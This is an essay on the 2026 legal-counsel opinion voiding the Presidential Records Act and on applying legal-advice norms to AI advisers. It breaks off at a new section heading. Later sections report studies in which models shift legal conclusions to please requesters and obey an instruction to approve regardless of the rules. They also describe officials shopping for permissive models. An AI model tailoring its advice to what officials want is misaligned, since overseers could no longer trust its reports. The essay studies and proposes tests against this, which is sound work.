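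In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the office, argued against the act. He first noted that presidents from Washington to Nixon treated their papers as their own and took them home. In 1796 Washington refused to give the House papers about the Jay Treaty, even though the House had to vote money to carry the treaty out. When Congress wanted a former president's papers, it often bought them. Gaiser admitted that the country had lost valuable records this way, but pointed out that Congress had accepted the loss for almost two centuries.

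Congress changed course in 1974, after Nixon resigned. He left some 42 million pages and 880 tapes, and his agreement with the head of the General Services Administration would have let him order the tapes destroyed. Congress passed a law taking custody of the materials, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977 in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*. The 1978 act then made the records of every later president public property.

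Gaiser found no constitutional power that could support the 1978 act. Congress may investigate in order to legislate, but in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about House subpoenas for Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court held that Congress needs a more specific justification when it wants a president's papers. The act covers all official records permanently, whether or not Congress is considering a law. Congress may regulate agencies it created, but it did not create the presidency. It pays for the president's computers, but if paying gave it control over what he writes on them, it could take the Supreme Court justices' papers too. Congress may also help the president carry out his powers, but Gaiser thought this law hindered him. He concluded that the whole act was invalid.

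### Was the question concrete?

The 2010 memo tells OLC's lawyers to avoid abstract questions. Warrington had asked only whether the act was constitutional. Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, argues that answering him broke this rule, because no pending decision depended on the answer and the White House later told a court that it was still preserving its records. Shaub is a law professor who has worked at OLC and in the White House Counsel's Office.

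His criticism is partly right. The act imposed daily duties on the White House, and Warrington issued new record-keeping rules for its staff the day after Gaiser signed the opinion, so the answer had a practical use. But the question was much broader than that use required. Warrington's rules still required staff to keep most of their records. They loosened the requirements mainly for text messages, which staff had to keep only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. OLC could have considered only whether the White House may discard the other texts, and might have answered by interpreting one section of the act.

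The broad answer affected matters that Warrington had no evident need to raise. For example, the act governs the records of former presidents. Shaub notes that House Republicans had used it to request President Biden's records about his autopen use, and that the Trump administration granted the requests over Biden's claim of privilege. If the whole act is void, a Democratic House could not use it to request records from Trump's first term.

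A narrower question might also have produced better evidence. Gaiser wrote that the White House Counsel's Office spent "a considerable amount of time" complying with the act, but he gave no hours or costs. The Justice Department offered no figures in court either.

### The clause OLC left out

OLC's lawyers are supposed to address every reasonable counterargument, but Gaiser's 52-page opinion does not mention the Constitution's Property Clause. The clause lets Congress make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for territory "or other Property belonging to the United States". If a president's official papers belong to the United States, the clause is the most obvious source of authority for the act.

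Shaub writes that he would deduct major points from a first-year law student who did this. A national commission recommended the legislation that became the 1978 act, and the commission's legal memorandum began its constitutional analysis with the Property Clause. The Justice Department relied mainly on the clause when it defended the Nixon law in 1977. In 2026 the department's litigators gave the clause its own section in their briefs defending Gaiser's conclusion.

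Those briefs suggest what OLC could have written. The litigators argued that nobody at the founding would have expected presidential papers to become federal property. They also argued that "other Property", which follows "Territory", does not include government papers. In their view, Congress can regulate what the government owns but cannot turn a president's private papers into public ones. According to Shaub, Goldsmith has also raised some arguments for a narrow reading of the clause, although he is one of the opinion's severe critics.

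On May 20, 2026, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the department's arguments in *American Historical Association v. Trump*. Founding-era dictionaries defined property to include goods as well as land, and the Supreme Court had applied the clause to electricity from a federal dam and to wild animals on federal land. The government also generally owns what its employees write for their jobs. The department's best point was that presidents had been an exception to this rule for most of the country's history. Bates answered that Congress could end the exception for future presidents, because they would not yet own any papers for Congress to take.

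Because of the omission, Warrington received a confident answer that did not warn him about the Property Clause argument, one of the two arguments on which the administration then lost. The omission does not prove that Gaiser's conclusion was wrong, since there was a respectable reply to that argument.

The other argument was based on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out its own powers and those of the rest of the government. Bates wrote that OLC had not mentioned Congress's power under this clause to organize the government's operations. That criticism is a little harsh, because Gaiser spent about a page on whether the clause lets Congress assist the president. He concluded that a law that "burdens rather than facilitates" executive power falls outside it.

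This principle has some basis in the clause's wording, but a law can burden one president and help the next. Shaub recalls that when he worked in the White House Counsel's Office, it asked the Archives for earlier administrations' records because nobody there knew firsthand what those administrations had done. Gaiser also did not cite *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the leading case on how broadly to read the clause, or *Ex parte Curtis* (1882), on which Bates relied. In *Curtis* the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on political contributions among federal employees, partly because they promoted integrity in government. The Justice Department's litigators repeated Gaiser's principle in their brief and cited only his opinion for it.

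Shaub's other main criticism is that Gaiser spent most of his effort on a justification that the act does not need. Washington and his successors were refusing demands from Congress for particular documents, whereas the act mainly requires a sitting president to keep his records. Gaiser would answer that advisers speak less freely if they expect the public to eventually read their words. Shaub also accuses Gaiser of contradicting himself by treating the act as a tool of congressional oversight and later describing its core purpose as public access. This criticism is less convincing, because Gaiser cited the goal of public access as evidence that Congress had no legislative need for the records, which is consistent with the earlier passage.

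Other former OLC lawyers were equally critical. Shaub calls the analysis by Christopher Fonzone, a former head of OLC, "devastating", and the critiques by Fonzone, Goldsmith and Martin Lederman "withering". The critics served in administrations of both parties, and Goldsmith ran the office under President George W. Bush.

### The 1977 decision and the 1978 advice

Gaiser argued that *Nixon v. Administrator* concerned a different kind of law, because the 1974 act covered one president's materials after a scandal, while prosecutors still needed them. He also argued that Nixon had never disputed Congress's power to pass the act, so the Supreme Court had not decided that question. Shaub objects that Congress's powers do not grow because a scandal has occurred. But Bates, who ruled against the administration, agreed that the 1977 decision did not control the case, because the later act applies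 to every future president. Gaiser broke no norm by distinguishing the decision.

His second answer, that the Supreme Court had been wrong, is harder to reconcile with the best-view standard. OLC cannot overrule the Supreme Court, whose decisions are part of the law the president must follow. Gaiser wrote that the 1977 reasoning belonged to an "ancien regime", a phrase he took from a 2017 case about suing officials for damages. Shaub replies that *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a major separation-of-powers case, relied on the 1977 decision. Gaiser also cited *Zivotofsky*, but for the importance of historical practice.

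A legal adviser can reasonably tell a client that an old precedent looks vulnerable, but for the advice to be useful, the adviser should also explain that lower courts will probably keep following it until the Supreme Court overrules it. Gaiser told the president that he "need not further comply" with the act and gave no such warning. He could not avoid the problem entirely by distinguishing the case, because some of its reasoning applies directly to the 1978 act. For example, the Court thought that keeping the papers inside the executive branch made the intrusion on the president much smaller.

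OLC's own past advice also contradicted Gaiser's position. In 1978 Lawrence Hammond, a deputy at OLC, testified to a House subcommittee that Congress could make presidents' official papers public property. He thought this was "not subject to serious challenge". Gaiser disclosed the testimony in a footnote, described it as an observation made in passing, and wrote that it had "not withstood the test of time". Testimony about a bill is not a formal opinion, and the 2010 memo allows OLC to change its position, so Gaiser partly met the norm by disclosing the old advice and giving reasons.

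The reasons are thin, however. Bates quotes another part of the 1978 testimony, in which OLC found "no substantial separation of powers problems". Gaiser left this out, although the separation of powers was half of his argument. He cited a 1992 appeals court decision that the government had taken Nixon's property when it seized his papers. But Bates points out that the court treated the 1978 act as a separate question because the act applied only to future presidents. *Mazars* would have been a better example of a change in the law, though it concerned subpoenas.

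Gaiser also gave different weight to two periods of history. He took Congress's acceptance of private ownership before 1974 as strong evidence of the Constitution's meaning. But he wrote that presidents' compliance with the act since 1978 could not make an invalid law valid and might only reflect a wish to avoid conflict. Congress may also have accepted private ownership only to avoid conflict. The earlier practice may deserve more trust, for example because it lasted longer and was closer to the founding. But nearly fifty years of compliance by presidents of both parties, including Trump in his first term, is still evidence that the act does not cripple the presidency.

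### The injunction and the appeal

The American Historical Association and American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued five days after Gaiser signed the opinion. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington later brought a second suit. The Justice Department first argued that the groups had suffered no injury, because Warrington's rules were consistent with the act's preservation requirements.

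Bates found three gaps in the rules. They could allow staff to delete official messages on personal phones, they did not cover records that the president or vice president created, and they did not require notice to the Archivist before the president destroyed anything. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not promise that the president would give such notice. The department also argued that the act discouraged candid advice and burdened the White House. Bates replied that the delay before release and the right to claim privilege protected advisers, and that Warrington had voluntarily imposed similar work in his own rules.

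Bates granted a preliminary injunction, which means he thought the groups would probably win but had not finally decided the case. He ordered White House officials to comply with the act and not to rely on OLC's opinion or Warrington's rules. According to CBS News, the order covers Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, her deputy Stephen Miller, the National Security Council and employees throughout the Executive Office of the President. It took effect on May 26. It does not cover Trump or Vice President Vance, but their aides must preserve any official records the two men send them.

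The injunction also does not cover the Justice Department or the National Archives. Bates saw no sign that the Archives had changed its practices. But two days after Gaiser signed the opinion, Trump appointed Ed Forst, the head of the General Services Administration, as acting archivist. OLC's opinion presumably still binds Forst, since a preliminary ruling against other officials does not finally settle the law for him. Shaub worries that the opinion leaves Forst free to do what he wants with half a century of presidential records.

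The government appealed. In August, lawmakers, national security veterans and former archivists filed briefs supporting the injunction, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). The appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 16. The judges pressed the government's lawyer to say what limits there were on a president's authority over his work documents, as Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) called the administration's claim "especially bold" and said the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

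### Advice about nobody in particular

On August 10, OLC answered another broad question from the White House Counsel, about whether executive privilege can protect the president's communications with private advisers. OLC acknowledged that the request did not identify any adviser or subject. It concluded that the privilege can protect a communication that meets three conditions. The communication must concern the president's official decisions. It must be either with the president or one that he or his direct advisers asked for and received. It must also have been confidential from the start and remained so.

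The rule against abstract questions exists because the facts often decide the case. Suppose a steel executive calls the president about tariffs, and a congressional committee later demands his notes of the call. If he was mainly asking for help with his own company, the call may not have concerned an official decision in the relevant sense. It may also matter who asked for the call and whether the executive later described it to his business partners. OLC's conditions identify these issues but do not settle them. The executive's lawyer can still cite the opinion to argue that the privilege covers private advisers, and may leave out the conditions.

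There are reasons to answer anyway. A president may want to know before a conversation whether it will be protected, and an adviser who is unsure may be less candid. Naming the adviser in a published opinion could also reveal the relationship that the privilege is meant to keep confidential. But the White House could have given OLC the details privately, or OLC could have worked through a few invented examples. The published opinion reflects neither, so it seems a clearer breach of the rule than the April opinion, which at least concerned a specific statute that the White House had to follow every day.

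The lack of facts may also have hidden a conflict with OLC's general practice of avoiding questions that are likely to come up in pending lawsuits involving the government. The American Bar Association was suing over the administration's measures against large law firms and had subpoenaed Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer and adviser. The Justice Department asked the court to block the subpoenas, partly because of executive privilege. If the White House Counsel had asked about Epshteyn by name, OLC would have had an obvious reason to decline. Nothing in the request shows that the Counsel had him in mind, and the White House was also preparing for congressional investigations after the November elections.

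OLC also made the law sound more settled than it was by writing that courts had recognized the privilege for private advisers. The leading appeals court decision, *In re Sealed Case* (1997), extended the privilege to communications that the president's advisers had "solicited and received from others", but it did not decide whether "others" included people outside the government. The court also warned against expanding the privilege too far. OLC could have argued that the reasons for the privilege apply equally to private advisers, while telling the Counsel that no court had yet squarely agreed.

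### Haste, pressure and a conclusion fixed in advance

The words "Property Clause" do not appear in the April opinion, as anyone can confirm with a search, though it takes a lawyer to know that the clause matters. The August breach is even easier to see, because OLC itself recorded that the question did not name anyone. Shaub also thinks OLC either rushed out the April opinion for the White House or deliberately distorted the analysis to reach the result the White House wanted.

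The evidence for haste is mixed. Missing such an important clause suggests that the lawyers hurried, but they also wrote a 52-page opinion with a long historical section. Shaub notes that much of the history came from a 1982 OLC opinion on presidents' refusals to give Congress information, and that Gaiser borrowed heavily from a January 2021 opinion on congressional oversight of the White House. Lawyers working from those opinions could have written a long document fairly quickly. Gaiser did not say when Warrington made his request, so readers cannot tell how long OLC spent on it.

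Warrington's new rules came out one day after the opinion, so he probably knew its conclusion in advance. He may have dictated it, but he could also have learned it through ordinary practice, since the 2010 memo allows OLC to keep the White House Counsel informed about its work. Shaub suggests that the White House may have wanted to justify Trump's handling of records at the end of his first term, which led to his indictment. Gaiser mentioned that prosecution as an example of how far expectations about presidential papers had shifted, but this doesn't show that it influenced his conclusion.

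Gaiser and his colleagues may also have believed what they wrote. Lawyers who already thought that the act intruded on the presidency might not have looked very hard for a clause that supported the act, and a second deputy with the same outlook might not have noticed the gap. Drafts, reviewers' comments and the original request could help show whether the gap came from this shared outlook or from pressure or haste, but OLC has not published them.

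Gaiser could have added three pages on the Property Clause, using the arguments that the department's litigators later made. His opinion would then have met the rule on counterarguments much better, but it could still have been written to reach a conclusion someone had requested.

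## Applying the advice norms to AI legal analysis

OLC's April 2026 opinion on presidential records left out the Property Clause, an omission that a second reader with different assumptions might have noticed. An AI system could be that second reader or write the first draft of an opinion. In either role, it would advise a human official, who would decide what to do with its analysis.

It is not publicly clear how often agency lawyers now ask AI what a statute means. In May, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that even the most advanced systems had yet to fundamentally transform the executive branch, though they expect that to change.

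Judges have been more open to AI. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds. Judges have also punished lawyers for filing AI-written briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

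### A test for the best-view standard

Nobody can see whether an OLC lawyer reached a conclusion because she believed it or because the White House wanted it. An AI model is easier to check in one respect, because someone can ask it the same question repeatedly without it remembering the earlier attempts. The best-view standard implies, among other things, that the model's conclusion should not change with who asks or what answer they want, and people can test this.

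The correct legal answer can sometimes depend on who is asking. For example, a statute may let the president close a road but not let the interior secretary do so. A fair test therefore keeps the facts and the legal question fixed, including whose action is at issue, and changes only the requester's identity and wishes.

Suppose an agency collects 100 yes-or-no legal questions and asks each one in three versions. The requester hopes for yes in the first version, hopes for no in the second, and states no preference in the third. The results might look like this.

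| Pattern of answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer in all three versions | 80 |
| Yes when the requester hopes for yes, no when the requester hopes for no | 14 |
| No when the requester hopes for yes, yes when the requester hopes for no | 3 |
| Same answer under both hopes, but a different one when nobody states a hope | 3 |

The model changed its conclusion on 20 questions, but the requester's hope may not have caused every change. Random changes would go against that hope about as often as they matched it. Three changes went against it, so about three of the 14 that matched it were probably also due to chance. The hope therefore seems to have decided the answer on about 11 questions. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 3 only about once in 80 tries.

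Whether 11 in 100 is tolerable depends heavily on how hard the questions were. If the 80 stable answers were all to easy questions, the requester's hope determined the answers to more than half of the 20 hard ones. OLC mostly gets hard questions, so a test of an adviser for OLC should use them too.

A model that answered no to everything would pass this test. The agency should therefore also make a change that ought to alter the answer, such as replacing "shall" with "may" in the statute, and check that it does. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) used this kind of check in a study of rule-based decisions. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 and the lender required 680. A moving story about the applicant's hardship should not change the refusal, but raising the score to 700 should.

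Counting conclusions also misses subtler forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms such as leaving out an uncomfortable concern and sounding as certain as the user does. Two memos could both conclude that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, while only the one written for a White House that wants that conclusion omits the counterargument based on the Property Clause. The agency should therefore compare the counterarguments and stated confidence in each version, as well as the conclusions.

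A model could pass all these checks and still be wrong every time, because consistency shows only that the requester is not influencing the answer. To measure accuracy, an agency could use questions that courts decided after the model's training ended, so the model could not have memorized the results. But many of OLC's questions never reach a court, and a model that does well on litigated questions may not do as well on those.

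### How far models' legal readings move

Some of the variation in a model's answers is due to chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned 500 split federal appeals decisions into short questions about which side should win. They asked three models each question 20 times, in identical words and with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

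These are older models, and one differing answer in 20 was enough to count as unstable. But a legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same considerations. An official who received only one answer could not have told from its quality that asking again might produce the opposite.

Wording can matter much more. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 older models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3, whether insurance policies covered 138 losses. They phrased each question in nine ways that should all have led to the same decision. One version swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and another asked whether the person was *not* covered. The decision was the same in all nine versions for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question.

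That result makes the models look worse than they would to an ordinary user. Some wordings contained double negatives that would also confuse people, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly models with little or none of the later training that chatbots receive. GPT-4, which had more of that training, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings for about half the questions.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The researchers had four AI models write arguments for each side of 15 split appeals decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, then tested 20 set-ups of the same or other models as judges. Most of these models date from 2025. In one experiment, the researchers gave the judge arguments from both sides and then reversed their order. In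 another, they asked for a decision without any arguments, then supplied an argument for the opposite side only, both as a fresh question and as a reply to the model's first answer.

| Model | Changed when the order of the two sides was reversed | Changed after a one-sided argument, asked afresh | Changed after a one-sided argument, as a reply to its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
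| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(The first four rows use each model's higher reasoning setting, and the last uses the lowest.)

Chance may explain part of the figures in the first column. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92 percent of runs. A model that consistent can still give different answers in up to about 15 percent of pairs of runs, so Gemini's 11 percent does not clearly show that the order of the arguments mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97 percent of runs, which would explain at most about 6 percent, so the order probably did affect its answers.

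The jump from 11 to 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more worrying for an adviser. The argument was no better the second time. The main difference was that the model had already answered and a user was now objecting, much as a White House lawyer might object to OLC's first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 became slightly harder to persuade in the same situation, so not every model has this problem. The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of the user's wishes, because the user supplied an argument as well as an objection.

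Research outside law supports this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven families of models and found that, when a user stated a mistaken belief as an opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average. According to *SWAY* (2026), Fanous and colleagues (2025) found that objections with citations were the most effective kind on factual and medical questions. This is worrying for legal work, where nearly every objection comes with a citation.

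A requester can also influence the answer without stating a hope, by describing the facts favorably. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 461 simulated consultations built from Chinese and American court cases. Each simulated client described the dispute from their own side, and the model had up to ten turns to ask questions before writing a legal memo. A panel of AI judges compared the memo with the court's findings, and human experts agreed with the panel on about 95 percent of a sample of its decisions. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

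In one case about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 percent of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims. But it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. It scored zero on resolving the legal issues. An agency's general counsel who asks about a plan will usually also describe it in a way that favors their own side, and readers may trust a polished memo that never questions that description more than they would a sloppy one.

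### Evidence that models resist pressure

Other experiments found models less swayed by sympathy and emotion than people. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment in which 31 federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. Precedent strongly affected the answers of GPT-4o, an older model, but a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, though it had influenced the judges. Chun and Elkins similarly found that emotional stories had almost no effect on eight models' decisions about health care, loans and education.

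These findings are encouraging, but an adviser's main problem is pressure to reach a particular result, rather than sympathy for a defendant. Chun and Elkins also inserted a direct instruction to approve the application regardless of the rules, and seven of the eight models obeyed it. A model may thus ignore a sad story and still follow the kind of order an OLC lawyer is supposed to resist.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) offer the best evidence that a model can read a legal text well. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it. Practicing lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and the models 88 percent, and different models with different instructions kept giving the same answer. The hidden terms provided right answers to check the predictions against, although some critics had argued that nobody could test AI interpretation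 because legal texts have no accessible right answer.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still did better than the people did on the unusual terms. But unusual provisions may matter most to an official reading a statute, since Congress often passes a law to depart from the usual rule. A contract also records what two parties agreed, while a disputed statute may have no hidden text that would settle its meaning.

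A somewhat sycophantic adviser can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model made more accurate decisions on average where an objective answer existed, and the useful information outweighed the flattery. That average may not apply to a president who already has skilled lawyers and consults the system mainly when he badly wants a particular answer.

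### Building in the drafting rules

These researchers' results suggest how an agency could adapt OLC's drafting rules for an AI adviser and where copying the rules directly would fail, though none of the researchers set out to copy OLC's procedures.

The 2010 memo calls for a concrete question. An AI adviser could withhold its conclusion until it has the proposed action, the statute and the facts that might decide the case. Faced in August 2026 with the question of whether executive privilege covers private advisers, it would have asked which adviser, what subject and who started the conversation. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, however, GPT-5.5 asked only 58 percent of the follow-up questions that legal experts considered necessary. Models also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. A fixed list of required facts, which software can check before the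 model starts, would be safer than relying on the model to identify what is missing.

When the White House Counsel asks a question and no agency objects to the plan, the Office of Legal Counsel may receive no detailed brief at all. An AI system could write the missing briefs every time, because briefs for both sides now take much less work to produce. An AI system instructed to defend the Presidential Records Act would probably have found the Property Clause, because the Justice Department had relied on that clause in 1977.

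Two briefs also seem to reduce sycophancy, which Suttle and Lillis think largely disappears when a model hears from two parties, because there is no single user's position to adopt. But the result can then depend on which side has the stronger advocate. When one side had the strongest AI advocate and the other the weakest, the stronger advocate won between 63 percent and more than 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The same model should therefore write both briefs, with the same instructions and the same amount of computing. The adviser should then read them in both orders and tell the official if the conclusion changes.

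The analogy with OLC fails most clearly for the second reviewer. Suppose the drafter misses an important clause in 10 of 100 opinions. If an independent reviewer also misses such clauses one time in ten, only about one opinion in 100 goes out with the mistake. But if the reviewer is a second copy of the drafter and misses nine of the ten clauses the drafter missed, nine opinions go out with the mistake, and each has a record of a second review.

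*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested AI judges on customer-support conversations and found that most models agreed with themselves on repeated runs far more closely than they agreed with other companies' models. Agreement from a second copy of a model is therefore weak evidence that the first was right. Using another company's model would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each matched the court's decision only slightly more than half the time, yet matched each other 79 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their answers had been unrelated. Similar training may explain the difference, but the short summaries that both models read may also have favored one side.

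A human second deputy is still valuable for this reason. The agency could also have the reviewing model answer the question before it sees the draft, so the draft's conclusion does not influence the model's answer.

OLC's lawyers must say when they have had too little time. An AI system can produce a long memo in minutes, so its time matters less than its access to sources. A model trained on public documents will lack information about most unpublished OLC opinions, and a reader could not tell from a fluent answer that a classified opinion contradicts it. The system should therefore list the collections it searched, the date of the search and anything it could not open.

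Agencies can test whether a model recognizes that legal material is missing. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), models read a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed and try to choose the right description from a list. In one version, they may also answer that none of the choices is correct. An agency could similarly remove the controlling statute from a file and check whether the model reports that the file lacks the necessary legal authority.

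Giving a model more documents does not always help. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another, and gave them versions of the laws with misleading changes to dates, scope or relationships. The instructions allowed the models to discount sources that looked wrong, but the models still tended to trust the altered laws, and larger models did so more. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025. A system that relies on an agency's own summary of the law could confidently repeat the agency's errors. It should retrieve the official text, and someone should check each citation, as OLC's paralegals do.

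A stored record of an AI analysis could be more complete than OLC's files, because software can keep the exact question, the instructions, the sources, every draft and the model version. It should also keep every attempt. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of approving a plan each time an official rewords the question. After five independent attempts, the chance of at least one approval is about 83 percent. Purushothama and colleagues warn about this kind of repeated asking, which they call "prompt shopping". If the file holds only the approving memo, it looks like ordinary advice, and a reader can't see that the model usually rejected the plan.

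The record might still not show why the model reached its conclusion. Posner points out that a model can give plausible legal reasons that did not produce its answer. Human lawyers do this too, but a colleague can question them afterward, and they may remember being told what the White House wanted.

An agency that publishes an AI-assisted opinion could also publish the instructions given to the model, the model version and the results of tests like the one with 100 questions. Outsiders could then put the question to the same model, which they cannot do with the lawyers who signed an opinion in 1998. This works only while the model remains available. Suttle and Lillis had to use a newer version of Gemini in their follow-up experiments because the one they tested earlier was no longer in service. An agency would therefore need a contract that preserves old versions. It could still withhold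 classified opinions, which outsiders are already least able to check.

### Methods of interpretation and developers' own rules

These procedures do not settle how the adviser should read a law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest taking methods of interpretation from law itself. They use "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Part of their proposal concerns how a system should reason when its rules do not clearly cover a situation.

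Kolt and colleagues describe several ways an AI system could interpret legal rules. It could compare a new case with earlier decisions, much as OLC uses its past opinions. It could apply canons of construction, which are traditional rules for reading legal texts, such as the rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things like those already listed. Or it could interpret a rule in light of its purpose and of broader principles such as fairness. Kolt and colleagues do not choose between these methods, and they doubt that systems can yet make the complex moral judgments that some of the methods require.

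The paper is mainly about how AI systems should interpret the rules that govern their own behavior, but its idea extends fairly naturally to a system that advises officials. OLC's 2005 and 2010 memos gave lawyers different instructions about original meaning. An AI adviser would also need some instruction on this, or it would follow whatever habits its training had produced.

The timing of that instruction matters, as it does when a president tells OLC which method to use. Officials could quickly have an AI adviser analyze the question under original meaning, then under purpose, and keep the reading that permits their plan. The agency should therefore commit to a method in advance and publish it. The adviser should also say when a different respectable method would lead to a different answer, so that the official knows how secure the conclusion is.

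An agency's instructions to an AI model are added to the developer's. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, but the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and a person's instructions are normally the best evidence of their intent.

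These two values can conflict for a legal adviser. A White House lawyer who asks for an opinion that a plan is lawful may want to know whether it is lawful, or may want a document to show other people. A model that follows the lawyer's intention will give its best view in the first case but may write a brief in the second. The best-view standard removes this ambiguity for OLC's lawyers. An agency could write the same rule into its instructions for an AI system, and have the system label any advocacy it writes so that nobody mistakes it for advice.

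Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the company wants its models to behave and why, is closer to OLC's language on candor. The version published in January 2026 calls for Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear, and includes the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh. But this guidance is general and covers every kind of user. It does not specify how much weight a model should give a 1978 OLC opinion, or whether the model should adopt the executive branch's view of a dispute with Congress.

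Published rules also show only what a company wants its models to do. Some models in the experiments above were sycophantic even though their developers did not want them to be. Kolt and colleagues add that companies often choose their principles opaquely and with too little public input. OLC's memos have a similar weakness, since the office writes its own rules, but OLC is at least part of the government that must bear the consequences of its advice.

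### Independence when the client writes the instructions

An agency that buys an AI adviser can normally configure it, including whom it works for, what sources it uses and how cautious it is. The three kinds of independence that matter for OLC's lawyers would each mean something different for such a system.

Independent judgment would mean that the agency can supply facts, sources and a method but cannot dictate a conclusion. An instruction to approve whatever the secretary proposes plainly violates this, but a role instruction such as "You are counsel to a president who believes in strong executive power" is harder to judge. Role instructions are common in legal software, and *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) identifies the danger as selective use of legally relevant information, which a reader may not notice. One way to check is to run the same 100 questions with and without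 the instruction. If it changes 15 answers, all in the client's favor, it is working as a demand for approval even if it isn't worded as one.

The threat of dismissal should influence a model less than it influences a lawyer who needs the salary, but an agency can get an agreeable adviser without threatening anyone. It could try five models on a few sensitive questions and buy the one that approves most often, or wait for a more permissive update. Replacing a model looks like routine maintenance, so it would draw less scrutiny than a president replacing the head of OLC. Independence of position would therefore require safeguards on the choice of model. The agency could commit to one version for a fixed period, and a separate office, such as the inspector general, could review new test results before approving any change.

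AI could help most with access to legal review. An AI system could review overnight the dozens of measures that Goldsmith thought were too many for a handful of White House lawyers in early 2025, and the White House could set its software to block any draft order without a legal memo attached. Fewer orders would then go unchecked because everyone is busy. But an official who wants to avoid an unfavorable answer could still leave out important facts or ask a different system.

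No arrangement of this kind replaces the threat of resignation, which led President Bush to change Stellar Wind in 2004. An AI adviser that objects can only write its objection down, and the official who receives the memo can delete it. The AI also has no career to lose. The lawyers who wrote the torture memo still have to answer for it, but a model that wrote a similar memo would only be taken out of service. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but also wants to keep the government's business and may never learn what a classified system advised.

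O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government AI systems will by default be built to obey and keep secrets, so they will lack the reasons that lead some human employees to refuse orders or talk to the press. They leave open whether such systems could report automatically to Congress in appropriate cases. A more modest option for an AI legal adviser might be to notify an inspector general whenever an official goes ahead with a plan the system has found unlawful. Even if the president is entitled to overrule the advice, the inspector general would know that he had received it.

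Even that safeguard depends on who controls the software. If the head of OLC wanted the office to approve more plans, he would have to tell his deputies and attorney-advisers, and some of them might object or remember the conversation later. With an AI adviser, one employee at the agency or the developer could add a sentence to the instructions, and the adviser might then be slightly more likely to approve every later plan. Lawyers reading its memos would see the same format and confident tone as before. To catch the change, someone outside the agency would have to keep a copy of the instructions and regularly repeat the test on questions the agency has not seen.

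## Should a government AI be bound by executive legal opinions?

Unlike an AI adviser, which only writes memos, an AI agent carries out computer tasks by itself. If a White House aide tells it to delete a folder, it must either do so or refuse, and it may have to work out what the law allows before any lawyer has looked at the question.

### The proposal for law-following AI

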